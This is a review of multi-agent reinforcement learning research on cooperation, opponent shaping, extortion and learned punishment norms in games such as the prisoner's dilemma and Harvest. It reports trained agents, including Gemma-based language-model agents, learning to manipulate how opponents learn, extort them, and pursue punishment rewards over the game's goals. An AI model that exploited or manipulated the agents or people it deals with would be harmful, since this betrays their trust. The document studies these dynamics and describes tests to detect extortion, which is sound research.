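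LOLA requires knowledge of how the partner learns and, in its basic form, access to the partner's parameters, which a competitor is unlikely to reveal. In the game Coins, LOLA agents with this access took coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for agents that had to infer the partner's policy from its moves. Collecting at random would give 50 per cent. The method is also inconsistent when both agents use it, because each wrongly assumes that the other is an independent learner.

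### From shaping to extortion

Later methods work without a model of how the partner learns. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu, Willi and colleagues treat the partner's training as a longer game. The shaping agent chooses a policy for an episode, the partner learns from that episode, and the process repeats. The shaper maximises its reward over the whole sequence, so it can give up reward early to influence what its partner does later.

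The shaper learned to play tit-for-tat until its partner was cooperating enough, and then to exploit that partner. Against LOLA it averaged −0.73, better than mutual cooperation, while LOLA averaged −2.09, worse than mutual defection. LOLA was resistant to agents that anticipated its next step, but not to the shaper, which planned further ahead.

Game theorists call a milder version of this behaviour extortion. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player with a one-round memory can force a fixed ratio between the two players' gains over mutual defection. The table uses the standard payoffs to compare tit-for-tat with a strategy whose gain is three times its partner's.

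| What happened last round | Tit-for-tat cooperates | The extortionist cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 100% | 85% |
| Only the partner defected | 0% | 50% |
| Only this player defected | 100% | 27% |
| Both defected | 0% | 0% |

A partner averages 1.91 points a round if it always cooperates with this extortionist and 1 if it always defects. A learner that maximizes its own score therefore learns to cooperate, and the extortionist then averages 3.73. Both strategies punish defection, but the extortionist also withholds much of the reward for cooperating.

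Extortion may nevertheless be a step towards mutual cooperation. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues (2025) trained agents with learning-aware policy gradients, which also extend the agent's horizon over several of its partner's updates. They explained the resulting cooperation by noting that an agent profits from extorting independent learners, but when two such agents meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. A population therefore needs both independent learners, against which agents learn to extort, and other learning-aware agents, which limit the extortion.

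### Inferring the partner during a game

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that this process does not require a special learning rule. They trained recurrent neural networks that received the full history of a 100-round game. An agent scored 1 when both agents cooperated, 0 when both defected, 2 when it defected against a cooperator, and −1 when it cooperated with a defector.

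Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed partner. A fixed partner had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to work out which kind of partner they faced from its moves.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods, A2C, which is a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and predictive policy improvement (PPI). PPI trains a network to predict the next observation, reward and action, simulates 15 rounds ahead, and favours actions with better simulated results. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with one another.

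Cooperation collapsed in two variations of the experiment. In one, agents received a description of each fixed partner and a signal that identified other learners. This let them use a separate policy with learners, and they learned to defect against them. In the other, the researchers removed the fixed partners, and the agents again learned to defect. The second result is harder to interpret for PPI because the researchers also replaced its initial training data, which had come from games between fixed partners, with random moves. A2C had no such initial data, so the collapse of cooperation among A2C agents is better evidence that the varied partners mattered.

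Weis and colleagues then tested their explanation in stages. An agent trained only against fixed partners learned to identify a partner's strategy and adapt to it within a single game. Cooperating always lowers an agent's score by 1 point, and a partner's cooperation always raises it by 2. If the partner responds only to the agent's last move, cooperating therefore benefits the agent when it raises the partner's chance of cooperating by more than about one half. If such a partner's chances of cooperating after cooperation and after defection are set at random, this holds in about one case in eight. Agents score higher by exploiting most of the varied partners, so these partners did not simply teach them to be cooperative.

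This ability to adapt can be exploited. Suppose a partner cooperates 60 per cent of the time after the agent cooperates and never after it defects. An agent that always cooperates earns 0.2 a round, slightly more than the 0 it would earn by always defecting, while the partner earns 1.4. In the second stage, the researchers froze the adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort the larger share. The A2C agent earned about 1.25 a round, more than mutual cooperation pays, while the PPI agent earned about 0.9, slightly less than mutual cooperation pays.

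Finally, the researchers trained two extortionate agents against each other. Two of the fixed extortionists just described would soon end up in mutual defection, because each would answer the other's defections with more of its own. But the trained agents adapted during the game, so each could induce the other to cooperate more, and further training reinforced this shift. PPI pairs went on to cooperate. A2C pairs moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

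These stages show that each step can happen, but they do not prove that the steps caused cooperation in the mixed population. Behaviour partway through the original training supports the explanation that they did. Learning agents began games by trying to extort each other and then cooperated more, and they defected heavily once they had identified a fixed partner that did not reward cooperation. All of these results come from small networks playing one game of fixed length. A network that counted rounds reliably could score higher by defecting at the end.

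### Extortion by language-model agents

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested shaping with language models. Their shaper and its opponent, both based on Gemma 2 2B, chose each move by producing a single letter. The opponent updated its parameters after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes, and its prompt included a running count of the outcomes in those episodes.

The payoffs were 4 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. After training, the shaper averaged 3.96 points a round and its opponent 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, then reduced its cooperation to a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then gradually stopped cooperating. The results were similar when the opponent started out cooperating about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time.

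The opponent could have earned at least 1 by always defecting, so it had not learned a best response. This goes beyond the extortion Press and Dyson described, in which the victim does better by cooperating than by defecting. The shaper exploited how its opponent learned, and a best-responding opponent would have stopped cooperating.

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the extra information explained the result by giving an independent learner a count of earlier outcomes in the current episode. The pair still ended in mutual defection, so such a record is not enough on its own. However, unlike the shaper's record, the learner's restarted with each episode, and the learner also updated more often. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of a longer memory from that of a longer horizon.

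Shaping also produced cooperation when the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The opponent, whose payoffs had not changed, then averaged 2.86. With the original payoffs, the same method had taught the shaper to exploit its opponent. But the higher payoff meant that the shaper no longer faced a social dilemma, because it now gained more by cooperating with a cooperator than by defecting. So the result shows that a shaper can teach a selfish learner to cooperate when mutual cooperation already gives the shaper its highest payoff.

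All the opponents in these experiments were independent learners, and the agents could not talk. The results do not show how larger models would fare, or what would happen between two shapers.

### Telling a reciprocator from an extortionist

Testing an agent against a copy of itself may miss extortion, since LOLA agents and the PPI agents of Weis and colleagues cooperated with agents of their own type but took more than their share from others. Testing against a permanent defector cannot distinguish reciprocators from extortionists either, because both respond by defecting.

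A partner that always cooperates is more informative. Tit-for-tat and this partner each earn 3 points a round, whereas the extortionist in the table earns 3.73 and its partner earns 1.91. An assessor can also look at what the agent does after it defects against a cooperator. Tit-for-tat always returns to cooperation, but the extortionist does so only 27 per cent of the time. An agent that always defects would also fail both checks, so to identify an extortionist the assessor needs to confirm that the agent sometimes rewards cooperation.

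These checks can still miss an agent that shapes its partner gradually. The model-free shaper played tit-for-tat at first, so a short test would have classified it as a reciprocator. In a stronger test, the assessor freezes the agent's parameters, keeps its memory running across episodes, trains a new learner against it, and tracks both scores throughout training. If the learner cooperates more while its own reward falls below the mutual-defection level, the agent is exploiting the learning process. If both score above that level but the agent's gain stays several times the learner's, the agent is extorting its partner.

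An agent can limit its losses by tracking its own rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer's results-based agent stops cooperating if its average reward falls below a threshold. This protects against extortion only if the threshold is well above the reward for mutual defection. Otherwise the agent would keep cooperating with an extortionist who leaves it only slightly better off than mutual defection would.

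### What agents can see of one another

In the experiments above, each agent could observe its partner's moves. In a larger group, an agent may meet another agent whose recent behaviour it has not seen. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (2026), Leung, Turrini and colleagues studied 30 Q-learners that chose their own partners. Each agent remembered only the last move it had seen each of the others make, and used this to choose partners and to decide whether to cooperate.

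When agents could rely only on their own encounters, fewer than 20 per cent of games ended in mutual cooperation. The figure rose above 40 per cent when both members of a pair, not just the one that had chosen the other, learned from the encounter whom to select. When Leung and colleagues then let one randomly chosen outsider watch each game, mutual cooperation rose above 90 per cent and stayed there.

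For about the first 12,500 episodes, exploitation was slightly more common than mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat agents then spread through the population, and unconditional cooperators became more common after that. Unconditional cooperators do not retaliate, so they depend on the tit-for-tat agents to make defection unprofitable.

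## Who pays for punishing in a shared environment

When two players meet repeatedly, a player who retaliates gains if its partner returns to cooperation. In a larger group, everybody gains when a defector returns to cooperation, but only the agent that punished it loses some of its own payoff by doing so. Each member would therefore prefer someone else to do the punishing.

### The Harvest game

Researchers often study this problem in Harvest, a sequential social dilemma in which agents move around a grid and pick apples worth 1 point each. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, had five agents play games of 1,000 steps. In their version, a picked apple has a 5 per cent chance of growing back each step if at least three other apples remain within two squares, 2 per cent if two remain, and 0.5 per cent if one remains.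 Once a patch is bare, nothing grows there until the next game. An agent that leaves the last few apples alone keeps the patch productive, but the next agent to pass can take them.

Cooperation in Harvest is a pattern of harvesting over many moves, so researchers have to check by experiment that the game is a social dilemma. Hughes and colleagues trained cooperators by preventing some agents from picking apples in sparse areas, then compared their scores with those of unrestricted agents in groups with different mixes of the two. They confirmed that agents earn more if all cooperate than if all defect, but that each has a reason to defect, out of greed or fear. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to a newer suite of nine games, including three versions of Harvest. Agents train at least 50 times faster in this suite than in Melting Pot, an earlier one.

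### What agents do with a punishing action

The simplest design adds a punishing action to the game and lets the agents learn how to use it. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, gave deep Q-learning agents a beam that removed another agent from a Harvest-like game for 25 steps. Firing it deducted no points, but chasing and aiming took time. The agents found no benefit in the beam and soon stopped using it. After about 900 episodes, they had become so efficient at harvesting that they began to strip the map of apples. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random.

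The agents started using the beam again after about 1,500 episodes because they had learned that removing a rival left more apples for themselves, not to punish over-harvesting. They did this first when apples were scarce and later even when apples were plentiful. The total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level because fewer agents were picking at any one time. In a further experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. That agent took over a territory, harvested it sustainably and earned more than the others.

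A larger harvest therefore does not prove that agents are enforcing a norm. An assessor also has to check whether they target over-harvesters or simply whoever is in the way.

Hughes and colleagues instead used a fine that took 1 point from the punisher and 50 from the target. Ordinary learners still failed to sustain the harvest. Agents did better when the researchers gave them an aversion to earning less than others, which the researchers compare to envy. With five agents, the strongest results came from subtracting 5/4 of a point from an agent's training reward for every point by which another agent's recent earnings exceeded its own. If one rival is 10 points ahead, the agent loses 12.5 points a step, so it benefits immediately from giving up 1 point to fine that rival.

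One envious agent among five was enough to sustain the harvest, but the group lost a lot of reward to fines. Effective policing did not develop when the researchers delayed the envy signal. Envy did not help in Cleanup, a river-cleaning game like CleanUp-Lite. A fine can discourage agents from staying among the apples, but it does not directly encourage them to clean.

### Why learners stop punishing

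A public goods game illustrates the underlying problem. Each of five agents can put 1 point into a pot, which the game triples and shares equally. Each contribution returns 0.6 points to every agent, so the contributor loses 0.4 while the group as a whole gains 2.

Suppose an agent loses 0.7 points each time it fines a defector, and the defector starts to contribute after 50 fines. The punisher has then lost 35 points and gains 0.6 points a round from the new contributions. The three other agents gain the same 0.6 points a round without losing any points to punishment. Benefiting from punishment while leaving others to carry it out is called second-order free-riding. If every agent does this, nobody punishes and the defector never contributes.

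A very patient agent might still punish if nobody else would, since it would recover its 35 points within 59 rounds. But a learner with a discount factor of 0.9 gives a reward 50 rounds later a weight of only 0.005. It loses points immediately with each fine, so it learns to stop punishing long before the defector has learned to contribute. Agents that explore by punishing at random early in training also fine cooperators as well as defectors, so their fines give nobody a reason to cooperate.

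Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, explain why greater patience may not be enough. Standard reinforcement learning maximises reward within one episode, but an agent that receives an incentive usually changes its behaviour only after many updates spread over several episodes. The agent giving the incentive therefore gives up reward in one episode and benefits in later ones, and ordinary training does not connect the two. Yang and colleagues discuss rewards for good behaviour, but the same reasoning applies to fines.

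Their remedy is a form of opponent shaping. Each agent learns a separate function for rewarding others, and training adjusts this function according to what the agent earns after the recipients update their policies. They proved that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The method requires each agent to know or estimate how the others learn.

An older answer is a metanorm, under which members also punish anyone who fails to punish. Abreu's penal codes include such a rule. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) point out in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* that metanorms can lead to an infinite regress, because somebody then has to punish those who fail to punish the non-punishers. Designers also cannot count on agents to volunteer to punish. In 30 trials described in *Internal vs. External* (2026), language-model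 agents deliberating over their own rules never proposed costly punishment by peers. Several designers have therefore made punishing profitable or built it into their agents.

### Letting the punisher keep the fine

In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021), the punisher receives the fine, so punishing does not reduce its reward. The game pairs agents at random in each round. Each agent chooses whether to cooperate and, at the same time, whether to penalise its partner for cooperating, for defecting or for neither. If the partner makes the penalised move, the fine moves from the partner's reward to the punisher's, so their combined reward stays the same.

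Schmid and colleagues tested the design on groups of 32, 64 and 128 Q-learners in a public goods game with a multiplier of 2. Cooperation was low and unstable without penalties, but rose above 90 per cent with them in groups of every size. Larger fines worked better, and they far exceeded what an agent gained by not contributing. In a group of 64, that gain was 1 − 2/64 = 0.97 points, while the largest fine was 160.

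With that fine, about 50 of the 64 agents ended up cooperating and penalising defection. About ten cooperated but penalised cooperation, and about four defected and penalised cooperation. Penalising cooperation earned far more points than penalising defection. When 60 of the 64 agents cooperate, a cooperator that penalises cooperation collects 160 points in about 94 per cent of rounds, while one that penalises defection collects them in about 6 per cent.

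The majority could therefore have earned much more by turning on cooperators. They probably didn't discover this because the share of exploratory choices fell from 100 per cent at the start of the run to 0.01 per cent at the end. Schmid and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their two-player prisoner's dilemma, where the agents settled on cooperation even though the game with penalties had no stable equilibrium.

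The design thus depends on agents learning to penalise defection while defectors are still common, and then not looking for a better strategy. A designer could instead allow fines only for defection, but someone would then have to decide what counts as defection.

### Paying for justified punishment

Dasgupta and Musolesi tested whether a good reputation could make punishing worthwhile. Five deep Q-learning agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds. In some versions, each agent chose a partner at the start of an episode after seeing everyone's reputation. Cooperating raised an agent's reputation by 1 and defecting lowered it by 1. Punishing a defector raised it by 2, and punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3. An agent with a good reputation might attract more partners, and the extra games might make up for what it lost by punishing.

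An agent that punished lost 10 points and its target lost 3, but the punisher received a reward if the target had defected. When this reward was 7 points, punishing a defector brought a net loss of 3, and agents did not learn to punish. No population converged to cooperation. When the reward was 12, punishing a defector brought a net gain of 2, and populations learned to cooperate under every arrangement. Reputation and partner selection were therefore not enough to offset the punisher's net loss in this experiment.

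In the successful scheme, the punished agent loses 3 points and the punisher gains 2, as if the punisher kept part of a fine. Unlike in Schmid and colleagues' design, an agent that punishes a cooperator loses 10 points. This safeguard works only because the environment's rules already specify which punishments are justified.

Dasgupta and Musolesi used this scheme to compare direct punishment, in which the two players judge each other, with third-party punishment, in which a randomly chosen outsider judges each player. Direct punishment led to slightly less cooperation but the highest total reward. Agents often punished cooperators at first. Because defection remained common until about episode 350, they had many opportunities to learn that punishing defectors benefited them, and they eventually stopped punishing cooperators.

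Under third-party punishment, cooperation emerged earlier and reached a higher level, but agents never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest this happened because defectors became rare before all the agents had learned whom to punish. Combining direct and third-party punishment produced the most cooperation but the lowest total reward, because it doubled the opportunities for mistakes that reduced reward.

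Choosing partners had less effect than the reward for punishing. Partner choice slightly increased cooperation under direct punishment and smoothed out cycles of defection and punishment, but it slowed learning slightly when third parties could punish.

### Boycotting defectors

Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, spread the cost of enforcement across the group. Five agents gather apples under a rule that nobody may take more than three at a time. Four always comply, and one takes up to five. A detector flags the offender, which is easy here because the agents can see how much everyone collects. The compliant agents then learn to maximise

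own reward − B × average reward of the flagged agents,

where B sets the strength of the boycott. This encourages them to take apples that the defector would otherwise get, even when they could collect more elsewhere. If all five agents comply, each collects 984.7 apples per episode. The table shows the harvests when one defects, and how much the defector gains or loses compared with complying.

| Boycott strength B | Each compliant agent | The defector | Defector's gain from defecting |
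|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 976.0 | 1,063.3 | +78.6 |
| 0.5 | 963.8 | 1,013.9 | +29.2 |
| 1.0 | 949.5 | 891.7 | −93.0 |
| 1.5 | 948.6 | 871.7 | −113.0 |
| 2.0 | 909.9 | 818.0 | −166.7 |

An agent still gains by defecting at B = 0.5, but not at B = 1. At that strength, the four compliant agents together give up 106 apples to take about 172 from the defector. In a second experiment, where the defector could gather faster than weaker agents, deterring it required B = 1.5.

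Sun and colleagues also let two of ten agents choose between complying and defecting, while the other eight always complied. Without a boycott, each of the two earned more by defecting, whatever the other did. With B = 2, each earned more by complying, though only slightly more if the other defected (683.1 versus 677.8).

The design assumes that at least 80 per cent of agents comply and that all compliant agents join the boycott. In the experiment, the two agents could choose whether to obey the rule, but compliant agents could not choose whether to enforce it. An agent that obeyed the rule but maximised only its own reward could harvest wherever it liked while others gave up reward to maintain the boycott. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a strong boycott might reduce the share of compliant agents, and leave the question to later work.

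### Punishing by formula

Other designers have built in the willingness to punish. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave agents a motivation to punish behavior they had learned their group disapproved of. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024), cooperators punish with a set probability.

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* presents a more elaborate version, in which a formula decides when and how severely to punish:

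1. A neural network, the defection predictor, learns which of another agent's actions would most reduce the punisher's own reward in a given situation. It assigns a probability to each action, with more harmful actions receiving higher ones. An action counts as a defection if its probability is above an equal share, which is one half when there are two actions. Once trained, the predictor stays fixed.
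2. When another agent defects, the punisher fines it with a probability that starts at 1 and falls when punishing does not work. The probability equals 1 minus the share of past periods in which punishment failed. If it failed in three periods out of four, the probability is 25 per cent. Punishment counts as having failed if defections are still common and either have not fallen since the previous period or remain close to their earlier average.
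3. The size of the fine depends on how harmful the predictor considers the action. In a public goods game with partial contributions, the punisher imposed the full fine for contributing nothing, 79 and 70 per cent of it for two levels of partial contribution, and no fine for contributing fully.

The agents' policies then learn from their rewards after subtracting the fines they receive and the cost of those they impose.

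How large must the fine be in the five-agent public goods game, with an endowment of 1 and a multiplier of 3? Let δ stand here for the fine, not the discount factor. Contributing returns 0.6 points, costs 1, and avoids a fine from each of the four other agents. Training therefore makes contributing more likely when

0.6 − 1 + 4δ > 0,

which means a fine above 0.1. In the experiments, full cooperation took a larger fine. It appeared at fines of 0.3 or more for every punishing cost tested, up to 1.4, but at a fine of 0.2 only if punishing cost no more than 0.4. The formula leaves out this cost because an agent pays it whether or not it contributes. Near the threshold, however, a high cost made cooperation harder to learn.

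The researchers then tested the method in four environments. The first was Coins. The second was a snowdrift game, in which clearing a pile of snow gave all four agents 6 points but took 4 from the agent that cleared it. In the third, at least two of four agents had to hunt together to catch a stag, which was worth more than a hare. In the fourth, some of the twelve foragers could take forbidden berries worth 4 points, but doing so permanently reduced the value of ordinary berries from 3 points to 1. The table compares the group's total reward under the full method with its total reward under two reduced versions.

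| Environment | Full method | Punishment probability fixed at 1 | Untrained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 24.628 | 24.617 | 0.010 |
| Snowdrift | 119.618 | 119.458 | 31.804 |
| Stag hunt | 18.960 | 18.959 | 0.014 |
| Foraging | 439.283 | 438.760 | 60.645 |

Without a trained predictor, the agents did very badly. Removing the adaptive probability barely changed the result, partly because the trained agents rarely defected, which left little to punish. The totals also exclude fines and the cost of punishing, so they could not show any savings from punishing less. But the adaptive probability reduced punishment of opponents that defected regardless of the consequences, while the version with a fixed probability kept punishing them.

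Ordinary independent learners with an optional punishing action mostly failed to learn to use it effectively. The researchers also tested Schmid and colleagues' method, which did worse than these learners in the snowdrift, stag hunt and foraging games. They report that its agents pursued income from penalties and neglected the game's own rewards.

These results show that learners will comply when they face a reliable punisher, but not that they will choose to punish, because the formula makes that decision and the agents cannot switch it off. In the public goods game, the fine and the cost of imposing it are both 0.7 points. One fine exceeds the 0.4 points that a defector saves, so if agents could switch off the formula, four of the five could do so and leave the punishing to the fifth. That agent would lose up to 2.8 points a round until the others complied, and nobody would fine it if it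 stopped contributing. A direct test of second-order free-riding would let each agent learn whether to keep the formula switched on, and would count fines and punishing costs in its score.

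## How agents learn which behaviour to punish

An agent that can punish others also needs a way to determine which behaviour to punish. Most of the designs above specified this in advance, through a reward for punishing defectors, a detector that flagged anyone who took too many apples, or a network trained to label harmful actions. Two teams at DeepMind and partner universities have studied how agents learn which rules to enforce, and found that they can learn to enforce rules that do not benefit them.

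### A taboo on a poisonous berry

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) built a world where agents earn 4 points for each berry they eat. Berries are plentiful, so agents do not compete for them, but one colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, it starts earning only 1 point per berry. By then it has usually eaten many other berries, so it struggles to learn which one did the harm.

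A taboo can help because punishment may come much sooner than the poison's effect. When an agent eats a taboo berry, the other agents see it marked by a change of colour, but it cannot see the mark itself. Agents can fire a beam that takes 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. If the target is marked, the user also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears. Punishing therefore gains an agent points on average if more than 57 per cent (20/35) of its targets are marked. Each punishment of a marked agent still reduces the group's total by 20 points.

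Köster and colleagues trained populations of 12 agents, with eight playing in each game of 1,000 steps. They compared three sets of rules.

| Rules | Berries that mark the eater | Time spent poisoned | Group's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | None | Did not fall | Lowest once early learning was over |
| Important rule | The poisonous berry | Fell | Higher |
| Important rule and useless rule | The poisonous berry and one harmless berry | Fell faster and further | Highest in the middle of training |

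Under both sets of taboos, the agents first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only then ate fewer taboo berries. The totals include what agents lost by punishing, so the taboo on poison was worth enforcing.

### Why a useless rule helped

The benefit to groups of punishing agents for eating a harmless berry is less obvious. Köster and colleagues call the rule against eating it a "silly rule", and first reported its effect in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020). In the later paper, they divided training into ten periods. Groups with both the silly rule and the important rule earned significantly more in the fourth and fifth periods than groups with only the important rule. A smaller advantage in the sixth was not significant after correcting for testing ten periods.

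The proposed explanation is that enforcing a rule and obeying it require different skills. An agent enforces any taboo by spotting a marked agent, chasing it and aiming, but to obey a taboo it has to recognise a particular berry. With two taboo berries, agents break the rules more often early in training, which gives the others more marked agents to practise on. Once punishment is quick and reliable, agents learn more easily which berries to avoid, including the poisonous one. Later in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one.

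Köster and colleagues checked this by placing single agents in an empty room with either a berry or a marked agent. Agents trained with the useless rule were quicker to punish the marked agent and slower to approach the poisonous berry. Differences between populations are weaker evidence. Among the 15 populations with only the important rule, those that punished more in early training later spent much less time poisoned (a correlation of −0.79). Among the 15 with both rules, the correlation was −0.39, which could easily be due to chance.

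These results are a poor argument for adding useless rules to a real system. The advantage was temporary, and it arose because the agents had to learn how to punish from scratch. A designer could probably provide the same practice more efficiently by training agents to enforce rules before deployment.

### Learning a rule from other agents' punishments

Köster and colleagues' environment marked every violator, so their agents did not have to work out what the rules were. Vinitsky and colleagues removed these markings. Their agents share a public record of every occasion on which one agent was in range to punish another, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it punished. The researchers compare this record to a database of dashcam recordings from which self-driving cars could learn what makes local drivers honk.

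Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a neural network that takes a scene as input and estimates the probability that the group would punish the agent in it. An agent that punishes receives an internal reward if its classifier's estimate is at least one half, and a penalty if the estimate is lower. An agent that does not punish receives neither. In the main experiments, the penalty was twice as large as the reward.

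This arrangement can turn a chance pattern into a rule, which Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect. Unpunished occasions far outnumber punished ones, but the training procedure gives the two groups equal weight, so the classifier responds to whatever is over-represented among the punishments. Suppose that agents fire almost at random at first, and happen to hit agents that last planted red berries on 3 per cent of occasions and other agents on 2 per cent, with equally many occasions of each kind. A perfectly trained classifier would give the red planters a score of 55 per cent and the others 44 per cent. Every agent would then be rewarded for punishing red planters and penalised for punishing anyone else.

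Vinitsky and colleagues tested the method in two games. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster as its share of the field increases, so the group does best when it plants only one. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, half get twice as much from green, and none get extra from blue. Planting takes time away from eating, so each agent does better if the others do it. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, which makes free-riders easy to spot. The second game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, where apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning one kind.

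In both games, groups with the classifier coordinated better than groups of ordinary learners and earned more, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common colour came to cover more than half of the field on average. The gain must have come from a change in whom the agents hit, because they hit one another about as often as ordinary learners did in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in the Cleanup game.

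Some groups settled on blue. If agents happen to plant blue early and punish those who plant nothing, their classifiers learn to approve of planting blue, and the group can get stuck with a colour that nobody prefers. Blue may still be better than a slow-growing mixture of all three colours. But the bandwagon effect favours whichever pattern gets ahead first, and the agents' preferences may have little influence on which that is.

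Vinitsky and colleagues stopped the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps. When the classifiers kept learning in the Cleanup game, the group's reward rose sharply and then declined. The researchers suggest two possible causes. Once agents give up a behaviour, the record contains no new examples of it, so the classifier may stop predicting that the group disapproves. Alternatively, cooperators may still be punished by accident sometimes, and the classifier learns from this to mark them for punishment. Stopping the learning means that a designer has to choose when to fix the norm, and the classifiers cannot learn a new one afterwards.

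Agents that learned only from punishments they had observed themselves did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as agents with the full public record.

### When the reward for punishing takes over

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* tested the method in Coins in 2026, and it failed. Both agents maximised the internal reward and ignored the game, so they ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

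A likely reason is that the internal penalty stops working once punishment is universal, because it applies only when the classifier predicts that the group would not punish. When both agents punish everything, their classifiers learn that everything deserves punishment, and each further punishment earns a reward. Groups of two are especially prone to this because each agent's own behaviour makes up about half of the record it learns from.

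The method failed in one two-player game, but it may still work in larger groups. The paper also credits the method to a later work by Yaman and colleagues, so the version it tested may differ from the original. Still, any agents that earn a reward for punishing may pursue it at the expense of everything else, as Schmid and colleagues' agents did in the paper's tests.

Both DeepMind experiments make punishing rewarding for the agents. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they gave their agents a "hefty reward" for it, and a justified punishment earned almost as much as four berries. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents had to learn what to punish, but the designers gave them the motive to punish. Neither experiment therefore shows that agents would overcome second-order free-riding and enforce a norm if doing so reduced their own reward.

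*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation* calls direct rewards for punishers "clearly unrealistic", although its own agents punish only because a formula makes them. The objection is weaker for a platform whose operator can reward punishers. Agents with different owners and no such operator would need another reason to punish. Köster and colleagues suggest adding a metanorm by marking any agent that fails to punish a violator. They expect agents would learn to enforce this rule too, but did not test it.

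### Can punishment enforce harmful behaviour?

A classic argument from the study of cultural evolution implies that useless norms should not be surprising. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) considered group members who follow a "moralistic" strategy, which is to perform some required behaviour and punish anyone who fails to perform it or fails to punish others. If nearly everyone does this and the punishment is severe enough, a member who deviates loses more than it saves, whether or not the behaviour benefits anybody.

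Suppose the five-agent public goods game from the previous section halves the pot instead of tripling it. Each one-point contribution returns 0.1 points to every agent, so the contributor loses 0.9. If the other four agents each fine a non-contributor 0.3 points, an agent that refuses to contribute saves 0.9 points but loses 1.2 in fines. All five therefore contribute, and each loses half a point a round, although they would lose nothing if nobody contributed. With a tripled pot, the same fines would enforce a rule that benefits everyone.

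Agents in this group also have little to gain by giving up enforcement. While everyone complies, there is nobody to fine, so agents lose nothing by being ready to punish. After an occasional lapse, an agent that didn't fine the offender would risk being fined by the others.

Boyd and Richerson reached a different conclusion about punishment that benefits the punisher overall even when non-punishers face no threat. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarise it, such punishment may spread at first but cannot become more than modestly common, because of second-order free-riding. This limit does not apply in Köster and colleagues' world, because only the agent that punishes receives the 35 points.

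Fowler (2005), in *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation*, disputes the claim that punishment can enforce any behaviour, even a harmful one. In Fowler's model, individuals can decline to take part in the group's activity, and punishment can then enforce only behaviour that improves payoffs. In the halved-pot example, an agent that could leave would earn 0 instead of −0.5, so the group would soon lose its members. A harmful norm is therefore most likely to last where agents cannot leave, or where leaving would lower their payoffs more than the norm does.

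The experiments with learning agents support part of Boyd and Richerson's argument. Agents learned to avoid a harmless berry only because others punished them for eating it, and some groups settled on planting blue berries. But a useless taboo does an agent little harm when other berries are plentiful, and planting blue berries is only a poor way to coordinate. Neither experiment included a norm that left the whole group worse off than it would have been without one.

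Some evidence also suggests that bad norms can be less stable than good ones. Late in training, Vinitsky and colleagues saw the blue share drift slightly, perhaps because no agent prefers blue. In both experiments the designers rewarded agents for enforcing the norm, whereas Boyd and Richerson's moralists keep punishing because they would otherwise be punished themselves. A direct test would require agents to eat the poisonous berry and mark those that refused or failed to punish refusal. It could then compare groups whose members can leave with groups whose members cannot.

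### Norms as patterns of sanctioning

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) makes this arbitrariness part of the definition of a norm. In this theory, a behaviour is normative if a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. A pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because of precedent. The pattern must also apply widely among strangers, not only within a family or circle of friends.

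By this definition, the taboo on the harmless berry is as much a norm as the taboo on the poisonous one. A widespread habit of avoiding poison would not be a norm if nobody objected to others eating it. Tit-for-tat between two regular partners would not be a norm either, because it concerns only the pair.

Leibo and colleagues also explain enforcement without assuming that agents are rewarded for punishing. They model a person as something like a language model, which acts by predicting what someone in its role would do in the situation. Sanctions work as information for everyone who learns of them. Telling a friend that a prime minister behaved inappropriately does not punish the prime minister, but it affects what the friend expects of people in that office. Such agents sanction a violation because they have seen others do so in similar cases.

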